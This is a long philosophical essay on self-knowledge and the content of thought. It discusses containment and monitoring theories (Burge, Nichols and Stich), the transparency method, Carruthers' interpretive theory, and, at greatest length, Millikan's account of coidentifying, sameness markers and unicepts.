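Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, defend a theory of this kind as an account of human psychology. They picture a person's beliefs as tokens in a "Belief Box". Being in the box means having the causes and effects typical of a belief, such as being available for inference and for deciding what to do, rather than being in a particular place in the brain. A Monitoring Mechanism copies a token from the box, embeds the copy in "I believe that ..." and puts the result back in the box. In a passage from their 2003 book, reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, they say such a mechanism would be trivial to implement. They add that the same mechanism,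 or a parallel one, could report desires, intentions and imaginings.

The Monitoring Mechanism only detects mental states. Nichols and Stich think predicting what one will do or feel next is a separate ability with its own mechanism. They also say that the philosophical puzzles about externalism are largely irrelevant to their theory, though they expect any solution to be compatible with it. This may be too modest, because their mechanism would report contents correctly on either Earth or Twin Earth, provided that copying preserves content.

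In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Alvin Goldman proposes that a system identifies the content of its state and the type of state in different ways. It reuses the original state's content in the report, much as Nichols and Stich suggest. Goldman thinks it recognises whether the state is a belief, a desire or something else by detecting properties of the neural state, which doesn't require reading the content.

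*Doublemindedness* (Ismael, 2006) describes a system that represents its own states without copying them. Ismael imagines a filing cabinet that holds a file on everything in a room, including the cabinet itself. The cabinet's file can't contain a full copy of the cabinet, because that copy would need its own file on the cabinet, with another copy inside it, and so on. Instead, the file contains the note "see cabinet". Because of this note, the file on the table represents itself as well as the table, and the same is true of every other file and its subject. A file's representation of itself can't be inaccurate, because the file and what it represents are the same thing.

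This guarantee covers the vehicle, not the content. Under the second interpretation, the file on the table represents a file, and someone who knew only this wouldn't know that the file was about a table. Ismael draws a related distinction between two ways a system can refer to its own states. It can quote a state, which puts a copy inside a kind of mental quotation marks and suspends its ordinary meaning, or it can point at the state while using it. She compares quotation to an English speaker thinking that "cannelle" refers to cinnamon, where the quoted word only names itself and the speaker has to supply the meaning in English. Burge's Oscar uses his thought with its ordinary meaning instead of quoting it, and his larger thought is about water, and not just about a token in his head, only because he does this. Ismael drew her distinction to explain why an experience and a brain state can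 seem so different even if they are the same thing, not to solve Boghossian's puzzle.

### Answering by looking at the world

If somebody asks Ben whether he believes that there will be a third world war, he doesn't normally search his mind for a belief. He thinks about armies and governments. Evans made this observation in *The Varieties of Reference*, where he noted that we consider the same facts to answer this question as to answer the question whether there will be a war. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because Ben looks straight through his mind to the world. (The thesis that people can always tell whether two of their thoughts have the same content is also called transparency, but it is a different idea.)

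Fred Dretske applied a similar idea to perception in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). A driver learns how much petrol is in the tank by looking at the gauge, not the tank. In the same way, Dretske thought, someone can learn that she is having an experience of blue by looking at a blue thing, if she understands how the two are connected. Alex Byrne has turned the method for beliefs into a rule: "If P, then believe that you believe that P" (as stated in Kammerer and Frankish, *What forms could introspective systems take?*, 2023).

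This looks like a terrible inference. There are many facts that Ben doesn't believe, so the fact that a war is coming is hardly evidence that he believes it. *The Puzzle of Transparency* considers whether the question is really about how Ben is disposed to respond to his evidence. But it is unclear how he could learn about his own dispositions from facts about geopolitics. He might notice how he responds in thought to the evidence, but then we would have to explain how he knows about that response.

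Byrne answers that the rule works even though its premise is poor evidence. Ben can follow it only if he judges that there will be a war, and if he judges this, he believes it. His conclusion that he believes there will be a war is therefore true even if no war comes. This resembles Burge's argument, including in how it explains knowledge of content. P appears twice in Byrne's rule, first as a claim about the world and then inside a claim about Ben. Ben uses the same thought both times and doesn't have to identify its content. Oscar and his twin could both follow the rule, and each would attribute the right belief to himself.

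Copying starts from a belief already in the store, whereas considering the world can produce a new one. If someone asks Ben whether he believes Portugal has more lighthouses than Denmark, he may form an opinion on the spot and report it correctly. If he wants to know what he believed this morning, considering the world may mislead him, because he might have changed his mind while thinking. The method also doesn't extend easily to desires, since Ben can't find out whether he wants a war by considering whether there will be one. And it has to start from something he believes, so if he supposes for the sake of argument that there will be a war, he mustn't conclude that he believes it.

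### Thoughts that containment doesn't reach

Boghossian argues in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that Burge's account covers very little of what people know about their minds. People can have a thought simply by judging that they are having it, but judging that they believe, want or fear something doesn't make it true. For example, someone can judge that he believes that writing requires concentration without believing it. People also can't bring about a sudden fright by judging that they are having one.

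Timing is another problem. Suppose Ben thinks that writing requires concentration, and a moment later judges that he has just thought so. The judgement is about an earlier event, which might not have happened, so it doesn't make itself true. The earlier thought isn't part of the judgement, so it doesn't help to say that Ben would have been right if it had been. Boghossian regards knowledge of what one has just thought as the central case of self-knowledge.

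The copying theories were designed for such cases, and they handle them by giving up the guarantee of correctness. A mechanism could copy a thought just after it occurred, or copy a desire from a different store. It would ordinarily be right, but it could malfunction. Boghossian insists that self-knowledge is fallible, so he should regard this possibility of error as an advantage.

Sven Bernecker raises a related objection about attitudes. He argues that Burge may explain how Ben knows the content of his belief, that Alice is in Washington, but not how Ben knows that he believes this rather than doubts or imagines it. Bernecker adds that if externalism is true, people can be wrong about their attitudes in ways that they can't be wrong about the contents of their current thoughts. *In defence of Burge's thesis* replies to Bernecker and two other critics, André Gallois and Sanford Goldberg.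 It argues that their counterexamples are only apparent and that Burge's thesis is adequate for its proper task.

Burge's defenders have a point, because he claimed only that certain judgements verify themselves, and Ben's judgement about what he believes isn't one of them. But a general theory of self-knowledge still has to explain how we know our attitudes, and containment can't do that. In "I believe that R", the system copies R but adds "I believe" itself. Nichols and Stich can say that "I believe" is correct because the mechanism takes its input from the Belief Box, provided that it is connected properly. If a fault connected it to the tokens a person uses in imagining, she would sincerely report believing things she had only imagined, even though she got their contents right.

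So the attitude part of a self-report works much like Boghossian's scanner, attaching a fixed label to whatever comes from a certain source. This is less of a problem for attitudes than for contents because, on the usual view, whether a state is a belief depends largely on what it does inside the system. Moving Oscar to Twin Earth wouldn't turn his beliefs into doubts. But if Bernecker is right that attitudes also depend partly on the surroundings, the label might sometimes be wrong even if the system is wired perfectly.

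### Whether a guaranteed truth is knowledge

Suppose a man believes a mathematical theorem because he likes the typeface it is printed in. His belief couldn't have been false, but he doesn't know the theorem. Oscar's judgement about his own thinking may likewise be guaranteed to be true without being knowledge.

Anthony Brueckner developed the objection using closure, which is roughly the principle that people who know something can also know whatever they can see follows from it. If Oscar knows that he is thinking about the liquid on Earth, he should be able to conclude that he isn't thinking about the liquid on Twin Earth. But once he takes seriously the possibility that somebody has moved him, he can't be confident of this without investigating. Brueckner infers that Oscar didn't know he was thinking about the liquid on Earth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this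 as another case of the dispute over relevant alternatives, and notes that it isn't specific to Burge's view.

Burge later appealed to critical reasoning, in which people assess their reasons as reasons, to explain why these judgements are justified. Ben couldn't sensibly ask whether an old email is good enough grounds for his belief that Alice is in Washington without knowing that he has that belief. Burge concludes that thinkers are entitled to such judgements about themselves, meaning that they may rely on them without first finding evidence. Christopher Peacocke thinks that this may reverse the order of explanation. Perhaps we can use judgements about our thoughts in critical reasoning only because we are already entitled to them, in which case the entitlement needs some other source. He suggests that it comes from using the same concepts in the judgement as in the thought it is about.

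Gibbons and Jessica Brown appeal instead to reliability. This seems the most promising reply, because it explains what is wrong with the man's belief in his theorem. Believing whatever appears in an attractive typeface would often lead to false beliefs, and he was lucky that this one was true, whereas judging what one is thinking by thinking it never goes wrong. This won't satisfy people who require more than reliability, as Boghossian does in the case of Sam the clairvoyant. For them, Goldberg and T. Parent have suggested that the thinker might also have to notice that the judgement makes itself true. An adult can probably notice this on reflection, but a young child can't.

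A different objection is that containment gives people too much knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that starts from two things Oscar can supposedly know without investigating the world.

1. If Oscar is thinking that water is wet, then his surroundings meet some condition, such as containing water.
2. Oscar is thinking that water is wet.
3. So his surroundings meet that condition.

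Externalism seems to supply the first premise and containment the second. Yet nobody should be able to prove by reflection alone that the outside world contains water. The obvious response is to challenge the first premise, because Twin Earth shows at most that contact with water is enough for thinking about it, not that it is necessary. Burge suggested that someone in a world without water might acquire the concept by theorizing about H2O. Other philosophers accept both premises but deny that Oscar's justification for them carries over to the conclusion, because he was already relying on the conclusion.

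Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, clears Burge of this charge but argues that Burge's account of entitlement leads to a similar result when combined with his claim that such judgements are immune to brute error. Brute error is error that isn't the thinker's fault. *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998) describes the entitlement, as Burge understands it, as independent of whether anything outside the body fixes what people think.

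### Knowing that one thinks it and knowing what it is

Even if all this succeeds, the knowledge that containment provides is unsatisfying in one respect. A photocopier reproduces a letter in Hungarian just as well as one in English, and nobody would say that it knows what either letter means. Similarly, a mechanism that copied tokens into "I believe that ..." would copy a token with no content just as well.

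Parent (2015), in *Externalism and “knowing what” one thinks*, grants that accounts like Burge's show how someone can know by introspection *that* she is thinking that water is wet. He objects that they don't yet show how she can know *what* she is thinking, which he argues was the issue in the stories about switching planets. Similarly, a tourist who repeats a sentence from a phrase book may know that she has said it without knowing what she has said.

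Parent then tries to repair the account by following Steven Boër and William Lycan, who hold that whether someone knows what a thing is depends on the purpose. Knowing that the man at the door is the plumber is enough to let him in, but might not be enough for the police. For most purposes, Oscar knows what he is thinking if he can say that it is about water and not gin, though he doesn't know it well enough to say whether it is about H2O or XYZ. Parent also holds that we can know what we are thinking without committing ourselves to the existence of any particular thing. For example, we know what alchemists were looking for, although there is no philosopher's stone.

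This reply is reasonable, but it relies mostly on abilities that Oscar already had. He can tell water from gin, pour himself a glass and follow a conversation about rivers. These abilities make up his usable grasp of water, and putting the thought inside "I am thinking that ..." doesn't create them. If a thinker has such a grasp, containment carries it over into her thoughts about herself. The phrase-book tourist doesn't have it, so containment wouldn't help her.

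### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers doubts that people have anything like a Monitoring Mechanism for their beliefs. In *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013), he outlines his alternative, the interpretive sensory-access theory, which he had defended at length in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). On this theory, people learn about their own beliefs with the same mental faculty they use to work out what others believe. The faculty receives only sensory information, including what people see themselves do and the words and images that pass through their minds. It interprets this information so quickly that people don't notice the interpretation.

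The main evidence against copying is confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of their own minds. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned its position. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) says that other studies have found people attributing to themselves current or very recent thoughts that they almost certainly never had. Their mistakes are like the ones they make about other people. These studies are more damaging for copying than the stocking experiment, because the shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, not about what they were thinking.

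Nichols and Stich argue against a theory more extreme than Carruthers's, which they call "the crazy version". On this theory, which is much like Ryle's, people have only their behaviour and memories to go on. That doesn't explain how someone sitting quietly can say what she is thinking about, or how she has just solved a problem in her head. Carruthers's theory can explain this, because she may be talking to herself silently and can interpret those words as she would interpret somebody else's. His theory has more trouble if people also know about thoughts that come with no words or images. Carruthers would have to say that they aren't directly aware of those thoughts.

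According to the National Humanities Center, philosophers such as Nichols, Stich and Goldman have accepted that people sometimes monitor their thoughts and sometimes interpret themselves. Both sides therefore expect people to confabulate, so confabulation alone doesn't decide between the theories. To show that monitoring also exists, its defenders would need cases in which people were right about a thought without sensory evidence for it.

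Even if Carruthers is right, self-reports would probably still reuse contents. If Ben catches himself thinking "she'll have landed by now" and concludes that he believes that Alice is in Washington, he has to use his own thought of Alice, just as he would to interpret a colleague who said the same words. But he loses the guarantee that he has that belief. Reusing one's own thoughts to describe other people's can also get the content wrong. If Oscar heard his twin say that water is wet and took him to believe that water is wet, he would be attributing a belief about H2O to a man who had never encountered any. This mistake is less likely when Oscar describes his own thoughts, because the thought and the description come from the same person.

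### Other ways a system might introspect

Kammerer and Frankish suggest asking how any system could introspect, whether a person, an animal or a machine. They define introspection broadly, as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour. The definition includes the kind of interpretation Carruthers describes. It excludes a scientist studying scans of her own brain, because with current technology she couldn't normally use the results to control what she was doing at the time.

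Kammerer and Frankish compare possible systems along three dimensions. The first is how directly the system's states produce its representations of them. A mercury thermometer represents temperature directly, while a weather app on a phone does so through many intermediate steps. Burge's judgements are as direct as possible, since the thought is part of the judgement. The second is how far the output resembles a belief, whose parts the system can recombine and use in inference, rather than a sensation. The third is how far the rest of the system can change the way the process works. Some combinations don't seem to appear in any known theory of human introspection. Kammerer and Frankish imagine creatures that can't detect their emotions directly. Their brains monitor their raised voices and other people's frightened faces, and make them literally see red when they are angry.

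Introspective systems can also differ in what they represent their states as being. In this framework, a "neuralist" would be aware of its states as dopamine levels and firing rates, so it would know a great deal about vehicles but nothing about contents. A "controller" would be aware of its states only as abilities. A person might notice that she believes her bank card's code is 3336, while a controller would notice that it could withdraw money. Neither creature would represent its states as being about anything, so a system can introspect without knowing what its states represent. The framework is meant to cover artificial systems too, but it doesn't settle what underlies language models' reports about themselves.

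Kammerer and Frankish also mention information that people can't introspect but other systems might be able to. People can't generally tell when they acquired a belief, whereas an ordinary computer records when each of its files was last changed. If Oscar's memory kept such records, he could tell that he had formed one belief about "water" in 2000 and another in 2010, but he would still have to find out which planet he had been on in each of those years.

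## Knowing content by identifying two representations of the same thing

Containment assumes that Ben has a grasp of Alice, which is what Millikan's account addresses. Millikan proposes that knowing what one is thinking about means being able to recognise when one is thinking of it again. Ben can't compare his thought with Alice herself, but he can connect it with his other thoughts and perceptions of her.

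### An act on two thoughts

Millikan imagines all of a person's thoughts about the philosopher Saul Kripke as a story the person tells himself. He can keep track of which character is which. For example, he knows that the man who wrote a famous book about names is the man he once heard lecture. But he can't step outside the story to connect one of its characters to Kripke himself. On her view, knowing who he is thinking of consists in being able to keep track of the characters.

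She says "coidentifying" because Ben brings together two representations, his perception of the woman ahead and his thought of Alice. The ordinary word "identifying" would suggest that he takes a concept from his head and applies it to a woman in the street. Coidentifying is symmetrical, since he learns from what he sees that Alice is walking and also uses what he knows about Alice to understand what he sees. It can involve more than two representations. If Ben meets Alice again in the market and later learns that she is the mayor, he coidentifies his two perceptions of her, his thought of Alice and his thought of the mayor. If he then hears that the mayor is in Washington, he learns that Alice is there.

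People can coidentify two representations wrongly, just as they can believe something false. If Ben takes a stranger for Alice, he coidentifies two representations but recognises nobody. Recognising, like knowing, also takes more than being right by luck. If Ben takes every woman in a green coat for Alice, and one of them happens to be her, he still hasn't recognised her. To recognise her, he has to succeed through an ability, which for Millikan means a mechanism that evolution or learning has shaped for that purpose.

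Coidentifying isn't a judgement about thoughts either, since even a dog does it when it greets its owner. Millikan adds that it doesn't rest on a judgement of any kind, and inference shows why it can't.

### Middle terms

Suppose Ben believes that Bill is older than Sam and that Sam is older than Tom. He can conclude that Bill is older than Tom, but only if he takes the Sam in both beliefs to be the same person. Sam is the middle term, the element shared by the two premises that lets Ben combine them. Millikan points out that Ben must also treat his two thoughts of *older than* as thoughts of the same relation. Even inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p" needs a middle term, because p occurs in both premises.

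At some point Ben has to reason as though two thoughts are about the same man, without first judging that they are. A third belief, that the first Sam is the second Sam, would not remove this need, because it contains two more thoughts of Sam. It would help him only if he paired one of them with the Sam in his first belief and the other with the Sam in his second. If every pairing required a further belief, he would never reach the conclusion.

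The same kind of pairing occurs in perception, action and learning, as examples in Millikan's *Images of Identity* show. Someone notices something orange, something round, something that smells sweet, something the size of a fist and something within reach. There is probably an orange to eat only if these are all the same thing. A baby notices that someone scolded her for crying and that someone picked her up on three other occasions. What she learns depends on which of these four encounters she takes to be with the same person.

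Pairing can also join a perception to a desire. Suppose Ben wants to congratulate Bill on his engagement and sees two men talking in the lounge. His wish is about Bill, and his perception is about a man on the left and a man on the right. He walks towards one of the men only once he has paired Bill with that man. The wish and the perception are the premises, Bill is the middle term, and the conclusion is an action. Millikan calls such steps mediate inferences, whether they end in a belief or a movement.

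She turns this into a criterion on which recognising that two representations refer to the same thing *just is* being disposed to pair them as a middle term in mediate inferences. The criterion doesn't require speech, introspection or concepts of the mental, so it makes sense to apply it to a honeybee.

### Repeating a thought

Gottlob Frege's followers have long held that thinking of one thing twice differs from thinking of it *as* the same thing. A woman can think of Mark Twain and then of Samuel Clemens without knowing that they are one man. Millikan adds that this is true even if she thinks of him in exactly the same way both times. Suppose you see an apple on Monday and again on Friday, from the same angle and in the same light, and your brain responds identically. You have represented the apple twice, but you haven't thereby recognised it as the same apple, because your brain would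 have responded the same way to a second apple that looked just like the first. Conversely, if you keep your eyes on a moving object, you can see it as one object throughout, even if everything about its appearance seems to change.

A system could use repetition to represent sameness, but we can't assume that it does. The word "he" can occur twice in a sentence and refer to two different men, because repeating "he" in English doesn't indicate that the man is the same.

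*Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas* (Papineau and Shea, 2002), a review of Millikan's book, describes a case she uses to make the point. Zak, a philosophy professor, has selective amnesia after a stroke. Every morning he reads his doctor's name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm". He calls him "my doctor", but never remembers meeting him. We can suppose that Zak has exactly the same thought each time. Millikan's intuition is that he can't reidentify Dr. Helm. This seems right in at least one respect, because he can't combine what he learned about the doctor on Monday with what he learns on Tuesday. During a single visit, though, he can presumably keep track of him.

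### How a system could mark sameness

If repetition isn't enough, a system needs a sameness marker, a feature that controls which of its representations it pairs. Millikan describes six possible markers. The first comes from Peter Strawson, who in 1974 pictured a person's knowledge as a map. Each dot on the map stands for an individual, and the lines from it stand for what the person believes about that individual. When the person learns that two dots stand for the same individual, he erases one and moves its lines to the other.

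| Marker | What makes two beliefs count as being about Alice |
|---|---|
| One shared node | Both beliefs attach to a single inner token, like two lines that meet at one dot |
| Duplicates | Each belief has its own token for Alice, and the tokens have the same form, like one word in two sentences |
| Equals sign | The tokens have different forms, and a further marker links the two forms |
| Synchrony | The cells involved in both beliefs fire in step |
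| Strong connection | The units involved in one belief tend to activate those involved in the other, like Christmas lights on one string |
| Anaphora | The later token points back to the earlier one, as "she" points back to "Alice" |

A system might use different markers for different purposes. Strawson's map, for example, has one dot for each man but repeats the word "bald" beside every bald man.

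Synchrony is the marker with a neuroscientific hypothesis behind it. Different cells in the visual system respond to an object's shape, its colour and its direction of motion, and the brain somehow has to treat these as features of one object. Millikan cites studies of cats and monkeys from the early 1990s, which found that cells responding to the same object fired in step, on a scale of milliseconds. An outside observer could use this timing to work out which features belonged together. But the brain might not use it, just as the sky doesn't use the information about rain that black clouds carry.

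Millikan argues that something is a sameness marker only if the system uses it to control its mediate inferences. To test whether synchrony is one, an experimenter would ideally change the timing and see whether the animal then combined the wrong features. A correlation between the timing and the object, however strong, wouldn't show that the animal uses the timing this way.

Mistakes make the criterion harder to apply. For example, you can cross your fingers in such a way that the finger you see someone touch doesn't seem to be the one you feel them touch. If a system joins two pieces of information that came from different objects and reaches a false conclusion, it may have marked the information wrongly, or it may have marked it correctly and reasoned badly. We can't tell which inferences are valid without knowing what the markers are, and we can't tell what the markers are without knowing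 which inferences the system ought to make. Millikan breaks the circle by appealing to evolution. On her account, a system's marker is whatever marked sameness on the occasions that led natural selection to favour the system. She thinks that finding this out is no harder in principle than finding out how eyes are meant to work when many people's eyes work badly. Someone who doesn't accept that biological functions settle such questions would need another way to tell bad marking from bad reasoning.

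### Merging two concepts

The choice of marker might seem to make a big difference to a thinker. If Ben learns that Cicero is Tully and marks this by rubbing out a dot, he loses a concept, but if he marks it with an equals sign, he seems to keep both concepts and gain a belief about them.

Millikan argues that there is no real difference between linking two mental words with an equals sign and having one word with two shapes. In English, "skedule" and "shedule" are two pronunciations of one word, but "skin" and "shin" are different words, though the contrast in sound is the same. Two sounds are the same word if speakers treat them as the same word. This should also be true of mental words, except that no public convention has fixed in advance which tokens belong to the same word. Once the equals sign is in place, Ben treats his "Cicero" and "Tully" tokens as interchangeable in his reasoning,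 so for his mind they have become one word. On this view, learning that Cicero is Tully changes his mental vocabulary without adding a belief. The philosopher Michael Lockwood, following Strawson, had similarly described identity statements as requests to merge two mental files. Millikan accepts this but adds that the files have no main label. Alice's name, her face and a description of her each give Ben access to everything he knows about her.

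A merger is therefore hard to undo. If a historian announces that Cicero was not Tully after all, Ben has only one stock of information and would have to guess which facts were about which man.

Papineau and Shea find this hard to square with how easily people doubt identities they have accepted. A film fan who has long believed that Cary Grant is Archie Leach might read something in a magazine and wonder whether Archie Leach is Clark Gable instead. If he merged the two concepts long ago, he has no separate concept of Archie Leach with which to wonder this. People also seem able to ask whether Jim really was the man they saw robbing the grocery store without laboriously reconstructing separate concepts.

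Papineau and Shea suggest four ways Millikan could respond. Perhaps the mind holds some pairs of concepts in different formats, such as a visual and a theoretical concept of a circle, and can link them but never merge them. Perhaps someone who doubts an identity is thinking about concepts, and knows that other people have separate ones for Cary Grant and Archie Leach. Perhaps one side of the identity is often just a description, such as "the man who robbed the grocery store". Or perhaps people rarely accept an identity completely, and the brain treats two representations as the same in some pieces of reasoning but not in others. The first two responses would require Millikan to retract some of what she says. The last wouldn't, but Papineau and Shea admit that it would make her claim less interesting, since full mergers would then be rare.

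The last suggestion is the most plausible as a general answer, because it fits Millikan's own criterion. If a system pairs two thoughts by how it uses them, it can pair them for one purpose and not for another. Millikan considers a system that logs its mergers and the inferences that depended on them, so that it could reverse a mistake as a word processor undoes a command. She dismisses this as psychologically implausible, since nobody keeps a record of every time they have recognised their mother. This seems true of people, though a computer could keep such a log.

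Louise Antony rejects the whole idea of merging, in an exchange that Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) summarise in *Millikan and Her Critics*. Antony believes that people think in a mental language whose words are their concepts. On this view, someone who confuses the minerals jadeite and nephrite, both of which people call "jade", may have two good concepts and a false belief that the minerals are the same. Millikan would say that this person has one confused concept. She replies to Antony that how the mind uses a mental word must in the end determine which word it is, so the supposed belief would turn the two words into one.

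When the person discovers the error, he can drop a false belief and keep both concepts, but if he has a single confused concept, he has to separate it into two. Someone who first learned about two minerals and later heard that they were the same could probably recover quickly, while someone who had always called both "jade" probably couldn't. Either description is unlikely to fit every case.

### Evans's constraint and the steel ball

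Evans held that thinking of an object requires a concept of it, which he called an "Idea". Under his generality constraint, anyone who can think that Alice is slim must also be able to think that she is walking, or that she has any other property of which they have a concept. Many philosophers accept something like this constraint, because thoughts seem to have parts that people can recombine. But Evans also required the thinker to understand what it would be for Alice, as distinct from everybody else, to have each property.

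Millikan finds that Evans always explains this understanding as an ability to coidentify. For Evans, a person shows that he has a concept of a friend by recognising her on sight, for instance, and he understands what it is for "here" to be a certain place on a map if he can work out where on the map he is. Millikan concludes that the constraint is really about being able to make new, well-founded judgements about the same thing, and that having a concept of the thing consists in this ability.

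Millikan's reading explains why Evans thought that a man who remembers one of two identical steel balls wasn't really thinking of that ball. The man might someday come across a ball and take it to be the one he remembers, but he would be right only by accident. He therefore has a disposition to coidentify but not the ability to do so. Millikan disputes only Evans's conclusion that the man isn't thinking of the ball. She objects that an experimenter could return with the right ball and explain everything. Evans had tried to rule out this reply by stipulating that the man doesn't think of the ball as the one that caused his memory. Millikan answers that he would still understand the words "the ball you remember", and that only an animal or an infant could fail to understand them. So he does have a concept of the ball, although it is a very poor one and he will probably never use it.

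Evans and Millikan disagree more seriously about criteria of identity. Evans thought that a full concept of Alice rests on grasping what makes somebody the same person over time. Millikan doubts that thinkers use any such criterion, and she argues that grasping one wouldn't help Ben to recognise Alice anyway. We don't reidentify our friends by following their paths through space and time. Babies recognise their mothers, although research she cites suggests that children acquire concepts of time only at about four. People also ride bicycles without knowing any dynamics. In her view, philosophers have often confused the facts that make knowledge possible with what the knower has to know. Ben can keep track of Alice only because she occupies one place at a time, but he needn't have thought about that.

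Evans could reply that the baby responds to its mother without yet thinking about her. The disagreement would then be partly about which abilities count as thought. But Millikan's still seems clearly the better account of how people recognise things.

### Knowing better and worse

People can do most things better in some conditions than in others, and they can usually do them in more than one way. Millikan says that she can recognise each of her daughters in almost innumerable ways: by voice, the sound of her feet, posture, clothes, handwriting, nicknames and dozens of descriptions. There is no principled way to count these, and none of them defines Millikan's concept of that daughter. They are all ways of recognising the same person, just as different routes are ways of getting to the same school.

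A person's concept of something grows as they add ways of identifying it. When you meet someone in a crowd, you at first keep track of her only by following her with your eyes. Meanwhile you memorise her face, or perhaps just her clothes for the moment, so that you can find her again after losing sight of her. Later you learn her name and some facts about her, which let you gather information from people who mention her when she isn't there. Each way of identifying her helps you acquire the next. Some of the most basic abilities are probably innate, such as seeing a colour as the same in different light. People have to learn others, such as recognising a voice under water.

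On this account, knowing what one is thinking of comes in degrees. In her 2000 book, Millikan says that a person may know how to do something only under very restricted conditions or under many different ones, so a person can also come to know better what they are judging about. Nobody reaches the highest degree, because there will always be some disguise that would let Alice fool even her best friend. The lowest degree, which is very low, may be necessary for having a thought at all, and this is all Millikan keeps of Russell's Principle. Papineau and Shea illustrate it with the concept of the African dormouse. Anyone who has just read those words can start to collect information about the animal, and knows roughly what kind to expect, without ever having seen one.

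However, adding ways to recognise something doesn't always improve a concept of it. Each new way Ben has of recognising Alice can also lead him to mistake somebody else for her, so he benefits only if he can find out which ways to trust.

Ryder and colleagues report a different worry from Richard Fumerton. Millikan holds that the most basic concepts are of "substances", meaning anything about which people can learn something on one occasion and apply it on another, such as a person, a kind of animal or a material. Fumerton suggests that a baby may first grasp a bundle of properties, such as a certain smell and a certain voice. Millikan replies that the baby may detect its mother by her smell without having a concept of the smell. The baby's responses are useful only because they help it to deal with its mother, and on Millikan's theory the use of a representation determines what it represents.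 Fumerton wonders whether the difference is only terminological. Either way, a thinker would still need to coidentify, since properties also have to be recognised as the same again.

### Unicepts

In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan replaced the word "concept" with two terms, "unitracker" and "unicept". Bar-On explains in *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of notes that Millikan lightly edited, that the old word had covered both. A unitracker is a mechanism that picks out information about a particular thing from the many forms in which that information reaches the senses. A unicept is the element in a person's beliefs to which the unitracker attaches the information. Ben's unitracker for Alice lets him take a voice on the telephone and a figure in the distance as signs of the same woman, and his unicept of her brings together what he learns from both.

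Unicepts belong to individuals, and two people's unicepts of dogs may have nothing in common except that both are of dogs. On the usual view, by contrast, everyone who understands the word "dog" shares the same concept of a dog. Millikan still rejects this view in *Reply to Nick Shea*, where she observes that "conceptual analysis" and "conceptual engineering" both assume that there are such shared concepts. She also suggests in brackets that Shea's 2024 book *Concepts at the Interface* might have been called "Unicepts at the interface".

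The new terms keep the central idea of the old account. Bar-On's notes state that identifying is always identifying one sign as a sign of the same thing as another. They also link unicepts to Millikan's 1984 book, which already defined identifying in terms of operations, such as mediate inference, that succeed only if two elements have the same value.

The later book distinguishes more clearly between recognising something as the same and being able to think about it. To understand speech, a child has to recognise its basic sounds as the same from one speaker to the next. But many children learning to read find it very hard to notice these sounds and match them to letters. They track the sounds without having unicepts of them, because they have not yet needed to collect information about the sounds themselves. Edge detection in vision is similar. A system can therefore respond reliably to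 the same thing in the same way without having any thoughts about it.

Unicepts also explain why people can react differently to the same fact. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe Fred, who reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later he is upset to hear at the grocer's that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died. Twain and Clemens are the same man. Following Millikan, Mann and Pain say that Fred's two beliefs have the same content but use different unicepts, whereas many philosophers would say that the contents differ. Only one of the unicepts is connected to what Fred knows about his neighbour, so only the grocer's news lets him infer that his neighbour is dead.

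### What gives the pairing something to get right

Coidentifying two thoughts correctly means pairing thoughts that are about the same thing, so each thought must already be about something. But if, as Evans held, nobody can think of Alice without a concept of her, and that concept is an ability to pair thoughts of her, then thoughts of Alice seem to require an ability that itself seems to require thoughts of Alice. Millikan raises this problem at the end of *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of* and leaves it for other papers.

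Her theory of function suggests an answer, which Papineau and Shea explain using faces. People have an evolved mechanism for learning new faces. When it tunes itself to Alice's face, it produces an ability whose purpose is to recognise Alice, because recognising individuals by their faces made the mechanism successful in the past. Bar-On's notes give a simpler case, a duckling that hatches with a mechanism whose function is to make it follow its mother, whichever duck she turns out to be. The mechanism fixes on the first moving thing the duckling sees. If that is its mother, she is the mechanism's target from then on, even before the duckling has recognised her once, and every later pairing is right or wrong depending on whether it matches that target.

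This avoids the circle, but it makes Millikan's account depend on a theory of what abilities are for, whereas Burge's argument about containment works with any theory of content. Papineau and Shea note that Millikan intends her account of concepts to be compatible with theories of purpose other than her own.

Pairing thoughts can also change what they are about. Konrad Lorenz's goslings imprinted on his boots. Their tracking mechanism did its short-term job of following the first moving thing, but failed at its ultimate purpose. According to Bar-On's notes, what they were tracking was therefore equivocal between their mother and the boots. The notes treat Oscar similarly. After he moves to Twin Earth, his single concept of water comes to be of both liquids, rather than being replaced by a new concept or joined by a second one.

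The notes add that there is no sharp point at which such a concept becomes equivocal, and no theoretical need for one. This is acceptable for most purposes, but as long as it is unclear whether Oscar's concept is of H2O alone or of both liquids, it is also unclear whether he makes a mistake when he pairs a glass of XYZ with his childhood memories of swimming. If he keeps doing this for long enough, it will no longer be a simple mistake.

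### Whether this is knowledge

Suppose Ben is very good at recognising when he is thinking of Alice again. He can use that thought well, but it is less obvious that he knows what it represents.

Ben need not know *that* he is thinking of Alice. Millikan treats that knowledge as a separate problem, so her account doesn't compete directly with containment. Containment explains how Ben can truly say "I am thinking about Alice", and coidentifying explains what he has that a photocopier lacks when he says it. If someone asks him whom he means, he will answer by pairing one representation of Alice with another, such as "she's the one who lent me that book" with "there she is by the door".

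The two unsigned letters in the same handwriting are a harder case for Millikan, because the reader can combine what they reveal about their writer and we would still say he has no idea who it is. Millikan can answer that the reader knows the writer slightly, by handwriting alone, and would know the writer better if he could also recognise a face or a name. This fits the way people talk, since what counts as knowing who somebody is depends on the purpose, as it did with the plumber at the door. But it also means that the reader can only gain more and better ways of recognising the writer, and that there is no further fact about who the writer is for him to grasp. Some people will feel that this leaves out what they wanted to know.

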